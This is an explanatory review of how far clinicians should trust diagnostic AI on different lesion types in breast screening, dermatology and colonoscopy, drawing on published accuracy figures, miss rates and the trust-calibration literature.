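# How far clinicians should trust diagnostic AI on different types of lesion

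## What does it mean to trust a diagnostic model case by case?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in a medical image, such as a mammogram, a photograph of a mole or the video from a colonoscopy, and estimates whether the patient has a disease. Developers often sum up its quality in one accuracy figure, averaged over many kinds of lesion (patches of abnormal tissue). A model that does well on one kind can do badly on another, so clinicians have to judge, patient by patient, how much weight to give its output. Researchers call the match between a person's trust and what a machine can do "trust calibration". The idea is older than medical AI and comes from studies of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls.

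Suppose a radiologist is reading screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. In one woman's images, the AI has marked a spiculated mass, a dense lump with thin spikes running out from its edge. In another's, it has marked a cluster of faint calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks. Both examinations have a very high risk score, but the radiologist has good reason to treat the two marks differently.

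In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) took examinations from the Norwegian screening programme that two AI models had both placed in the riskiest 5%. Two radiologists reviewed 120 examinations with cancer and 120 from women who stayed free of it for up to six years. Calcifications alone accounted for about 70% of the marks in the cancer-free group and a quarter of the cancers. Spiculated masses accounted for 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms. The true rate of false alarms for spiculated masses is probably above zero, because the team drew its cancer-free group only from examinations that both screening radiologists had originally read as negative. Few radiologists would pass a spiculated mass as normal, so such a false alarm had little chance of entering the sample.

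The contrast is also partly due to the lesions themselves. *Diagnostic accuracy of digital breast tomosynthesis in combination with 2D mammography* reports that, in a diagnostic rather than a screening sample, 89 of 92 masses with spiculated margins were malignant, compared with 61 of 99 suspicious calcifications. A program that did nothing but mark spiculated masses as malignant would have been right about nearly all of them.

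### What the software produces and how researchers score it

An image-based model can output a score, a mark on the image, a class (a named category of finding), or several of these at once. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* entry for Transpara, a mammography product in the US government's device database, lists its outputs as the locations of calcification groups and soft-tissue regions, a score for each, and one score for the whole examination. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, the region scores run from 1 to 100, and the software converts the highest of them into an examination score from 1 to 10. A single region can therefore produce a 10, and the number alone does not show whether that region is a mass or a calcification group. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a competing product, classifies a finding as a mass, a calcification or a mass with calcification,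 according to *AI-CAD-Guided Mammographic Assessment of Tumor Size and T Stage*. Some software can also abstain. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested a product that sorts examinations into negative, positive and "unclassified", and leaves the last group to radiologists.

To score a model, researchers need a reference standard, the test or follow-up they treat as the truth. In cancer screening this is usually a biopsy for women with a suspicious finding and a period without cancer for everyone else. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. They knew which women had a cancer found at screening and which had an interval cancer, one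 diagnosed within 24 months of an examination that had not found it. If a score of 10 counts as positive, their data give the following results for the newer version.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score 10 | 778 | 11,827 | 12,605 |
| AI score 1–9 | 159 | 104,945 | 105,104 |
| Total | 937 | 116,772 | 117,709 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, here 778 of 937, or 83%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 104,945 of 116,772, or 90%. A radiologist looking at a flagged examination wants to know how likely cancer is given the flag. This is the positive predictive value, here 778 of 12,605, or about 6%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged examinations that are free of cancer, is 99.8%, but a test that flagged nobody would reach 99.2% because only 8 in 1,000 of these examinations had cancer.

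The model's measured sensitivity depends on which cancers the reference standard includes. It is 83% when interval cancers are included and 93.5% when only cancers found at screening are counted. The model gave a score of 10 to only 89 of the 200 interval cancers, some of which were probably not visible on the image. Larsen and colleagues also scored whole examinations and did not check where the model placed its marks, so their figures are better evidence of how far to trust its scores than of how far to trust its marks.

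The operating threshold is the score at or above which an output counts as positive. If a clinic lowers it from 10 to 8, the same model catches 82 more cancers and raises 24,539 more false alarms. Sensitivity rises to 92% and specificity falls to 69%. One threshold may not suit every lesion. Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, studied 194 lesions that radiologists had already called suspicious. On a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was 19 for lesions of low suspicion and 63 for those of moderate or high suspicion. The study came from a single clinic and tested the thresholds on the same cases used to choose them, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere.

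### The lesion types

A lesion type is a category of abnormality that doctors define by its appearance or its pathology (what the tissue shows under the microscope). For the breast, radiologists use the vocabulary of BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) compares the system's latest edition with the previous one. A mass is a three-dimensional lesion that takes up space and bulges outwards. A smooth, sharp margin suggests that the mass is benign, while a spiky one suggests cancer.

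Calcifications differ in how likely they are to be malignant. Kaplan and Aydemir put the chance at roughly 50–70% for specks that form fine lines or branches, and at 7–29% for the other suspicious shapes, including hazy, "amorphous" ones. Amorphous specks made up about three quarters of the calcifications behind the false alarms that Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed.

An asymmetry is an area of tissue with no counterpart in the other breast. It differs from a mass because its borders curve inward and fat runs through it. Asymmetries appear in about 3% of mammograms, according to *Mammographic Breast Asymmetry*, and most are harmless, often normal tissue that overlaps in the image. In architectural distortion, the normal pattern of the breast looks pulled out of shape, for instance by thin lines radiating from a point, but no mass is visible. Cancer, a surgical scar or a benign growth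 can cause it.

Most diagnostic work on the skin involves three cancers. Melanoma arises from pigment cells and is the most dangerous of the three because it spreads early. The lesions that most commonly resemble it are ordinary moles (naevi) and seborrhoeic keratoses, the waxy, stuck-on growths of older skin. Some melanomas have little or no pigment and look like a harmless pink bump. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, often appears as a pearly lump or a sore that will not heal, and it rarely spreads. Squamous cell carcinoma tends to be scaly or crusted and can look much like a wart or an actinic keratosis (a rough, sun-damaged patch that occasionally turns into cancer).

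In the colon, the lesions of interest are polyps, growths on the inner lining. Adenomas are benign polyps, but some become cancers over years, so doctors remove them. Sessile serrated lesions, called sessile serrated polyps in older papers, can also become cancers. They are easy to overlook because they are flat and pale with blurred edges, and a film of mucus often covers them. They also resemble hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless.

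### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the model will be right, together with a willingness to depend on it. Reliance is actually following the model's output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential account of the difference, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In its scheme, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A radiologist may therefore distrust a model's mark on faint calcifications and still call the woman back, because a missed cancer would harm her far more than an extra appointment.

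Studies often confuse trust with reliance. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise research that measures programmers' trust by how often they accept AI suggestions. They point out that many developers use these tools despite doubting their accuracy. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that AI researchers more widely measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance largely by how often users go along with the AI, although the two are different ideas. This measure has a further weakness in radiology. A radiologist who agrees with an AI mark on an obvious spiculated mass would probably have recalled the woman without it, so the agreement isn't evidence of trust or reliance.

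### Trust in one function of the machine

Lee and See use several terms to describe how well trust matches capability. Calibration is the overall match between a person's trust in a machine and its capability. A person can trust a machine more than its capability warrants, or less. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Functional specificity is how much a person's trust attaches to particular functions of the machine instead of to the machine as a whole. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or from one situation to another.

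An invented example shows how trust can be right on average but wrong for each type of lesion. Suppose that 90% of a model's marks on spiculated masses turn out to be cancer, that 30% of its marks on calcifications do, and that a clinic sees equal numbers of each. Overall, 60% of the marks are right. A radiologist who expects 60% from every mark is perfectly calibrated on average, but off by 30 points in every case. A colleague who expects 65% for masses and 55% for calcifications does distinguish the two, but with poor resolution, because her expectations differ by only 10 points while the model's accuracy differs by 60. Only someone who expects 90% for masses and 30% for calcifications trusts the model the right amount on each. Average calibration can also be lost if the clinic's case mix (the proportions of different lesions and patients) changes. With four calcification clusters for every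 mass, only 42% of the marks are right, so the radiologist who expects 60% now trusts the model too much on average as well, even though the software hasn't changed.

Trusting a model differently for each lesion type is functional specificity in Lee and See's sense, if finding masses and finding calcifications count as separate functions. This is close to literally true of Transpara, which searches for calcifications and soft-tissue lesions and reports them separately. A model that gives one score per image may have no such division in its design, so clinicians have to group cases by lesion type and check how the model performs on each group. A single overall accuracy figure doesn't show these differences, and Lee and See expected that people would need specific information at each level of detail to develop this kind of trust.

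*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) calls case-by-case trust "local", as opposed to "global" trust in the whole system, and argues that people need both. They fall back on global trust in unfamiliar situations, which for a clinician would be a rare lesion with no track record. However, Lee and See cite research on trust between people that found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. If the same holds for software, we may learn little about how radiologists treat an AI mark on calcifications by asking how much they trust AI in general.

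Temporal specificity matters because products change. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara, and of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the top score of 10 in the newer version and 11 fell from it. Among the 43 invasive cancers that rose and had a recorded appearance, 16 were spiculated masses, 11 were asymmetries and none were calcifications alone. The older version had already given a 10 to 56 of the 57 invasive cancers that appeared as calcifications alone, so there was little room for improvement. A radiologist who had learned to expect little from the older version on asymmetries would have had to revise that view, but would not have had to change their view of how it handled calcifications.

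### Misuse and disuse

When trust in automation does not match its capability, people tend to rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these errors misuse and disuse. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring the automation properly, while disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Clinicians misuse a diagnostic model when they follow it and it is wrong, and disuse it when they reject it and it is right.

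Parasuraman and Riley describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Screening mammography is vulnerable to this problem. In the table above, the model raises 15 false alarms for every cancer it flags. If most of those alarms are for calcifications, a radiologist may start to discount all marks, including those on masses. A radiologist who instead applies the same 60% figure to every mark will rely on the model too much for calcifications and too little for masses.

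Misuse and disuse can be identified only over a run of cases, because someone who rightly expects a model to be correct nine times in ten will still sometimes follow it into error. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) examined such runs from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. The AI's advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points. Appropriate reliance, by the study's own measure, stayed well below 50%, and disuse was more common than misuse. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have increased disuse, since people tend to hold on to judgements they have already made.

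## How much does a model's accuracy differ between lesion types?

Accuracy differs between lesion types by enough to matter for individual patients. One commercial mammography product misses some biological types of breast cancer about twice as often as others, and small tumours more than twice as often as large ones. False alarms are even more uneven, since most come from calcifications. The differences are harder to estimate for skin lesions and colon polyps, partly because some of the types that matter most are rare.

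### Missed breast cancers

Woo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive Breast Cancers Missed by AI Screening of Mammograms*, studied 1,082 women diagnosed with 1,097 invasive breast cancers between 2014 and 2020. They ran Lunit INSIGHT MMG on the women's mammograms and counted a cancer as missed if the software put no mark at its location. The software missed 154 of the cancers (14%), Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the software had missed, sorted the cancers into "actionable" ones, which looked suspicious enough to follow up, and those "under threshold". They judged 95 of the 154 missed cancers (62%) actionable. Every case they reviewed contained a cancer, which may have made them readier to call a finding suspicious.

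The miss rate varied with the cancer's molecular subtype. It was 17.2% for luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors, 14.5% for triple-negative cancers, which lack the three usual markers, and 9% for HER2-enriched cancers, which make too much of a growth protein called HER2. In *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Song points out that HER2-positive cancers often come with calcifications, while hormone-receptor-positive ones tend to look subtler. Radiologists don't know the subtype until after a biopsy, so they can't use these rates directly when they read a mammogram.

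The AI mammography software missed about 18% of tumours measuring 2 cm or less and 7% of larger ones, as calculated from figures in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* (Hall, 2025). Tumours of 2 cm or less made up 81.8% of the 154 missed cancers and 61% of the 943 detected ones. (Hall's text attaches these percentages to tumours larger than 2 cm, but the passage it quotes from Woo and colleagues shows that the missed cancers were smaller.) The missed cancers had also spread to the armpit lymph nodes less often (18% compared with 31%). The software therefore did better on more advanced cancers, although the purpose of screening is to find cancers earlier.

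The evidence on appearance is weaker. Reviewers who knew which cancers the software had missed gave a reason for each of the 95 actionable misses. They attributed 56 to dense breast tissue, 22 to a location outside the usual mammary zones, 12 to architectural distortion and 5 to amorphous calcifications. Calculating miss rates from these counts would require the total number of cancers of each type, including those the software detected. The count for dense tissue also needs caution because more than 70% of the women in the study had dense breasts, so most of the misses would have occurred in dense breasts even if density had made no difference.

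Software can miss a lesion even when it usually handles that type well. One of the misses was a 1.1 cm spiculated mass, partly hidden by dense tissue, in a 42-year-old woman. All three radiologists called it suspicious, but the software's score was too low for the mass to be marked.

Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the software missed, according to RSNA, so they cannot count on catching everything it overlooks. Because the study left out ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive cancer that often appears as calcifications, it may give an incomplete picture of how the software handles calcifications.

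### False alarms on mammograms

A study in which every woman has cancer cannot measure false alarms. The review of high-scoring examinations by Martiniussen and colleagues provides some data on them, and one of its two models was an almost identical version of the Lunit product. The table lists what that model marked in the cancer-free examinations and what the cancers looked like in the examinations with cancer. The calcification rows include calcifications that appeared with a patch of dense tissue.

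| Appearance | Cancer-free examinations | Examinations with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Spiculated mass | 0 | 35 |
| Other mass | 15 | 32 |
| Architectural distortion | 3 | 11 |
| Asymmetry | 13 | 2 |
| Amorphous calcifications | 67 | 10 |
| Coarse, uneven calcifications | 6 | 8 |
| Fine calcifications, varied in shape or forming lines | 1 | 22 |
| Typically benign calcifications | 14 | 0 |
| No visible finding | 1 | 0 |
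| Total | 120 | 120 |

"Calcifications" is too broad a category for judging this model's marks. Amorphous specks were nearly seven times as common among the false alarms as among the cancers, while fine specks that varied in shape or formed lines appeared in 22 cancers and only one false alarm. Specks were scattered diffusely through the breast in about a quarter of the falsely marked calcifications but in none of the cancers. Most of the asymmetries the model marked were false alarms, although the numbers are small.

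Marks are less reliable in practice than the table suggests, because Martiniussen and colleagues chose equal numbers of examinations with and without cancer. In their screening population, slightly less than 90% of the examinations with a score in the top 5% were free of cancer. The table shows twice as many cancers as false alarms for "other mass", but with nine cancer-free examinations for every cancer, there would be roughly four false alarms per cancer. This is only a rough guide, since the cancer-free examinations were not a random sample of the model's false alarms.

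The two studies suggest that a mark and the absence of a mark deserve different amounts of trust. Distortion accounted for 12 of the 95 actionable misses in the first study but only 3 of the 120 false alarms in the second. A mark on a distortion is therefore worth taking seriously, but when a radiologist sees a distortion that the software hasn't marked, the lack of a mark is not very reassuring. The more obvious problem with amorphous calcifications is that the software marks so many harmless ones.

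### A general-purpose model on mammograms

Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, tested a general-purpose model on 100 mammogram examinations from Saudi hospitals, all of which had led to a biopsy. The model flagged 58 of the 61 examinations with cancer and 35 of the 39 without. The radiologists' original reports had flagged 50 and 17 respectively. Because the model flagged 93 of the 100 examinations, it would have caught most of the cancers even if it could not recognise them. It identified the correct breast in only 37 of the 61 cancer cases.

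The study reports the highest sensitivity for architectural distortion (82%) and the lowest for microcalcifications (very small calcifications, 25%). The counts behind these percentages probably record whether the model named the right finding in women who had cancer, because for each type they add up to 61, the number of cancers. The percentages can't be the shares of cancers that the model detected, because the misses for the four finding types add up to 26 and the model missed only three cancers in total. If the counts do record named findings, they also show how often the model named a finding that was absent.

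| Finding | Named when present | 95% interval | Named when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural distortion | 9 of 11 (82%) | 52–95% | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Mass | 15 of 21 (71%) | 50–86% | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Asymmetry | 5 of 11 (45%) | 21–72% | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Microcalcifications | 4 of 16 (25%) | 10–49% | 15 of 45 (33%) |

The model did well on distortion mostly because it reported distortion so often. It reported distortion in 68% of the cancers without it, only 14 points less than in the cancers with it. It reported masses and microcalcifications more often when they were absent than when they were present. Asymmetry is the only finding for which the model appears to have much ability to tell presence from absence. Alarifi and colleagues advise readers to treat the model's prompts about diffuse tissue patterns as more useful than those about calcifications, but these counts give little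 support for relying on either.

### Skin lesions

How a model compares with physicians on skin lesions depends on whether it has to name the lesion or only say whether it is malignant. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot and colleagues (2026) compared three models with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, which deliberately included rare and atypical lesions. Each case included an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image (a magnified view through a lit handheld lens) and details about the patient. One model was an older image-recognition network. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a newer model for skin images. One version used only the dermoscopic image, while the other also used the photographs and patient details.

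The main task was to place each lesion in one of nine diagnostic categories. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience were right 74.2% of the time, and those with less than a year 59.1%. The image-only PanDerm was right 72.2% of the time, slightly less often than the experts and much more often than the beginners. The version with extra information scored 66.3%, and the older network 56.7%.

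When the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, the image-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians overall. A model can do relatively better on this task because some mistakes no longer count, such as calling a basal cell carcinoma a squamous cell carcinoma, since both are cancers. Calling a melanoma an ordinary mole still counts as a mistake, and may leave the patient untreated.

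The model outperformed the physicians largely because its specificity was 94%, compared with their 65%. With a balanced accuracy of 0.82, that specificity implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so the model would have missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The same calculation gives the physicians a sensitivity of 65%. These estimates conflict with Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), which reports that physicians had higher sensitivity than the AI. Both articles report that the most experienced dermatologists missed the fewest cancers. It is therefore safer for clinicians to trust a "benign" result from this model less than its overall score suggests, at least when an expert disagrees.

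Acral melanoma, which grows on the palms, the soles or under the nails, appears to be one of PanDerm's weak points. Dermatology Times mentions it in connection with the cancers that both versions of the model missed, but does not report how many of those were acral melanomas. The study's patients were largely of European ancestry, and few had dark skin. Acral melanoma makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin, so the study is a poor guide to how well the model would detect it in those patients.

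Some lesions don't belong to any category a model has learned. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs public contests for skin-image software, tested how algorithms handle such lesions in 2019. It gave entrants about 25,000 training images in eight diagnostic classes, then included lesions from other classes in the test images. Combalia and colleagues reported in 2022 that the algorithms correctly handled only 6% of these unfamiliar lesions, compared with 26% for expert dermatologists. The 25 best algorithms labelled nearly half of them malignant. The entries are now old, but the contest showed that a model's accuracy on familiar lesion types is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

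### Colon polyps

Polyp-detection software draws a box on the live colonoscopy video when it finds a possible polyp. In most trials, researchers randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with or without the software and compare detection rates, meaning the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one polyp of a given type. These trials measure how much the software adds to what doctors find without it. If the software marks every serrated lesion but the doctor would have seen them all anyway, the trial will show no benefit.

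*Use of artificial intelligence improves colonoscopy performance in adenoma detection* (Makar and colleagues, 2024) pooled 28 trials with 23,861 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 1.20 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 1.14 to 1.27). For sessile serrated lesions, the ratio was 1.10 (0.93 to 1.30). Makar and colleagues conclude that AI improved the detection of adenomas "but not sessile serrated lesion detection", and later reviews repeat the contrast. The interval for serrated lesions is too wide to justify so firm a conclusion, since it includes both a slight loss and a gain larger than the one estimated for adenomas.

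The software appears to help less with serrated lesions than with adenomas, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two effects is 1.20/1.10, or about 1.09. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of each estimate is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92, which gives 0.028 for adenomas and 0.085 for serrated lesions. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.028² + 0.085²), or about 0.09, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.91 to 1.30. Independence is only an approximation, because both estimates come from the same set of trials.

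The results for missed polyps are similar. In some trials, doctors examine the same colon twice and count what they overlooked the first time. Makar and colleagues found that the software cut the miss rate to 0.45 times its usual level for adenomas (interval 0.37 to 0.54) and 0.44 times for serrated lesions (interval 0.16 to 1.19). The estimated benefit was almost identical, but far less certain for serrated lesions.

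Other pooled analyses disagree about whether there is a gain for serrated lesions:

- Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, combined 48 trials and estimated the effect of each product separately. Detection of serrated lesions was 1.36 times as high with ENDO-AID (1.03 to 1.79) and 1.25 times as high with GI Genius (1.08 to 1.46). The result for a third product, CADEYE, was not statistically significant.
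- *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled four trials with 7,013 patients and found a ratio of 1.27 (1.11 to 1.47). For adenomas, seven trials gave a smaller ratio of 1.12.
- *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* found ratios between 1.20 and 1.56 for most products, but none was statistically significant.
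- Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026), in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describe another analysis of 48 trials, with 34,106 patients, that found no significant gain for any product.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, describe a pooled analysis of seven trials in which doctors missed fewer serrated lesions when they used AI.

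These analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most of their estimates are above 1, and they differ mainly in whether the intervals exclude 1. The software probably helps doctors find somewhat more serrated lesions, at least with some products, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The analyses also share many trials, so their positive results are not independent confirmations.

Much of the uncertainty arises because serrated lesions are much rarer than adenomas. Saridakis and colleagues put their prevalence at roughly 5–7% in people of average risk. In the trials pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024), doctors working without AI found adenomas in 36.7% of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% relative increase, a trial needs about 700 patients per group if the starting rate is 37%,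 and about 8,000 if it is 5%. Few trials are close to that size. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* cites one in which doctors found serrated lesions in 8 of 386 patients with AI and 7 of 380 without. The interval for the ratio ran from 0.42 to 3.11, so the data are consistent with AI doing anything from roughly halving the detection rate to roughly tripling it.

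The same problem occurs in routine practice. Ham, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, compared 474 patients examined with AI with 474 similar patients examined without it. Adenoma detection was 35.9% with AI and 26.4% without. Detection of serrated lesions was 5.5% with AI and 3.0% without, a larger relative difference but not a statistically significant one. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a much larger study, which found higher adenoma detection with AI across more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Data on that scale could show whether AI also improves detection of serrated lesions, if the hospitals' pathologists classify them consistently.

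A higher adenoma count also doesn't show whether the extra adenomas are small or advanced. Makar and colleagues found that most of the additional adenomas were diminutive (usually defined as 5 mm or less), with no significant difference for advanced ones, which are larger or have more worrying tissue. But Soleymanjahi and colleagues found a small increase in the share of patients with advanced growths, from 11.5% to 12.7%. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary removals, because doctors often remove what the software marks. In the trials that Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled, doctors using AI removed almost two extra harmless polyps for every ten colonoscopies.

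### Differences between products and versions

A model's error boundary is the division between the kinds of case it handles well and the kinds it handles badly. A clinician can't assume that one product's boundary applies to another. On mammograms, the older Transpara version that Larsen and colleagues tested gave its top score to nearly all the invasive cancers that screening had found as calcifications alone, but GPT-5.2 named microcalcifications in only a quarter of the cancers that had them.

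Similar products can differ too, but researchers need to run them on the same cases to find out. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* did this with colonoscopy video and found that the first version of GI Genius detected every polyp at least once, while the second version missed a flat serrated lesion in the right colon that stayed in view for more than ten seconds. Under German and US guidelines, the miss would have delayed the patient's follow-up by seven years. Yet the second version was better on average, marking polyps in 68% of the video frames that showed them, compared with 51% for the first. A better average therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement on every lesion, though one miss isn't enough to show that the update made the software worse at finding serrated lesions in general.

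Comparisons between separate studies are weaker evidence. Shinozaki and colleagues found a significant effect on serrated lesions for ENDO-AID but not for CADEYE, although the products' intervals overlapped substantially. Their analysis also combined different software versions under one product name. Martiniussen and colleagues found nearly the same mix of false alarms for both of their mammography models, but their sample did not include cases that only one model flagged, which is where any difference would show up.

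### How much of the difference could be chance

Accuracy figures for a single lesion type often rest on very few cases. The GPT-5.2 result for distortion, 9 of 11, is 82%, but its 95% interval runs from 52% to 95%. This is a Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples. For a proportion *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

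The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. It doesn't account for unusual patients, a doubtful reference standard or a table that reports something other than detection.

Martiniussen and colleagues found no spiculated masses among 120 false alarms, but the true rate may not be zero. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 2.5%. Even if the team had sampled false alarms at random, spiculated masses could still make up as many as one in 40 of them.

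Researchers who divide their data into many lesion types will nearly always find one on which the model appears to perform badly. Suppose a model has the same sensitivity, 80%, for six types of cancer, and a study includes 11 cases of each. The gap between its best and worst measured results will average about 30 percentage points through chance alone, so a clinician would be wrong to distrust the model on the "worst" type because of such a study. The finding is more credible if the researchers named the weak type in advance, or if it recurs in a second set of patients.

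More data would help, but a study needs roughly 230 cancers of one lesion type to measure a sensitivity of about 82% to within 5 percentage points. If 9% of cancers appear as distortions, as in the high-scoring sample that Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed, researchers would need about 2,500 cancers to find that many distortions. At the rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations that Larsen and colleagues reported, that would take about 300,000 screening mammograms. A national screening programme can collect that many, but a single hospital checking its own software usually can't. For uncommon lesion types, the hospital will have to rely on pooled data from other places that use the same version.

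## Why does a model do well on one lesion type and badly on another?

Some of the measured gaps between lesion types are due to chance, but others have causes that researchers can test. Developers train most diagnostic models by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their average error on labelled images. A model may do badly on a lesion type because it saw few examples, because the images show the lesion poorly or because many of the labels were wrong. It may also rank the cases well but still do badly because the clinic uses a threshold that suits other lesions better. Several of these causes often affect the same lesion type, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

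### Few training examples

Training a model to minimise its average error favours common lesions, because getting rare ones right lowers that average only slightly. Public collections of skin images are very uneven. HAM10000, a widely used one, has 6,705 images of moles, 1,113 of melanomas and only 115 of dermatofibromas (harmless firm bumps), according to *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* reports that a 2026 model trained on the ISIC 2019 contest images recognised 98.5% of moles but only 76.2% of squamous cell carcinomas and 78.6% of actinic keratoses. The paper attributes the lower figures to both a shortage of training images and the resemblance between these lesions and others, but its results can't show how much each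 contributed.

Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *4320 Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, tried to isolate the effect of rarity. Their training set of about 10,000 images contained only 10 acral melanomas and 97 acral moles. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen mole. Guessing gives 50%. The model scored 80.5% on non-acral lesions and 76.3% on acral ones. Retraining it with the acral images repeated ten times did not help, as its score on acral lesions was then 75.6%.

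Shah and colleagues suggest that special datasets for such subtypes may be unnecessary, because the model can learn the relevant features from other lesions. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because repeating ten photographs gives them more weight in training but adds no information about how acral melanomas vary. Photographs of a hundred different acral melanomas might have helped, especially as these cancers look distinctive. Under a dermoscope, their pigment often forms parallel lines along the ridges of the skin, according to Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses Between AI-Based Image Classification*. The original 4.2-point gap is also uncertain. With test sets of this size, its 95% interval is roughly −3 to +11 points, by a standard approximation.

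Better evidence comes from *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), which retrained a Google model for skin photographs with new cases and tested it on patients from Stanford Health Care. The model counted as right if its first three suggestions included the leading diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists. On photographs taken by clinicians, the original model was right 72.6% of the time. Retraining it with a random fifth of the Stanford cases raised this to 74.2%, while retraining it with a selection that favoured conditions scarce in the original data raised it to 83.7%. On photographs taken by patients, the two methods gave 77.1% and 80.2%, too close to tell apart. The choice of new cases can evidently matter as well as their number.

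### Detail lost when images are shrunk

Mammograms are much larger than the images most neural networks accept. *Ultra-high resolution, multi-scale, context-aware approach for detection of small cancers on mammography* gives a pixel size of 0.05 to 0.1 mm and dimensions of at least 2,300 by 1,800 pixels. Most research models shrink them to between 224 and 512 pixels a side, according to *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning*.

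Shrinking a mammogram from 2,300 pixels tall to 512 increases the width each pixel covers from 0.1 mm to 0.45 mm. A 10 mm mass still spans 22 pixels, but many calcifications measure only 0.1 to 0.5 mm, so each one fills about a pixel or less and blends into the tissue around it. In *MammoDiff*, Nasayreh, Osman and colleagues (2026) expected this loss of detail to contribute to their model's errors. The model used images of 256 by 256 pixels and missed 61 of 153 malignant cases. They did not test the explanation by running the model at a higher resolution.

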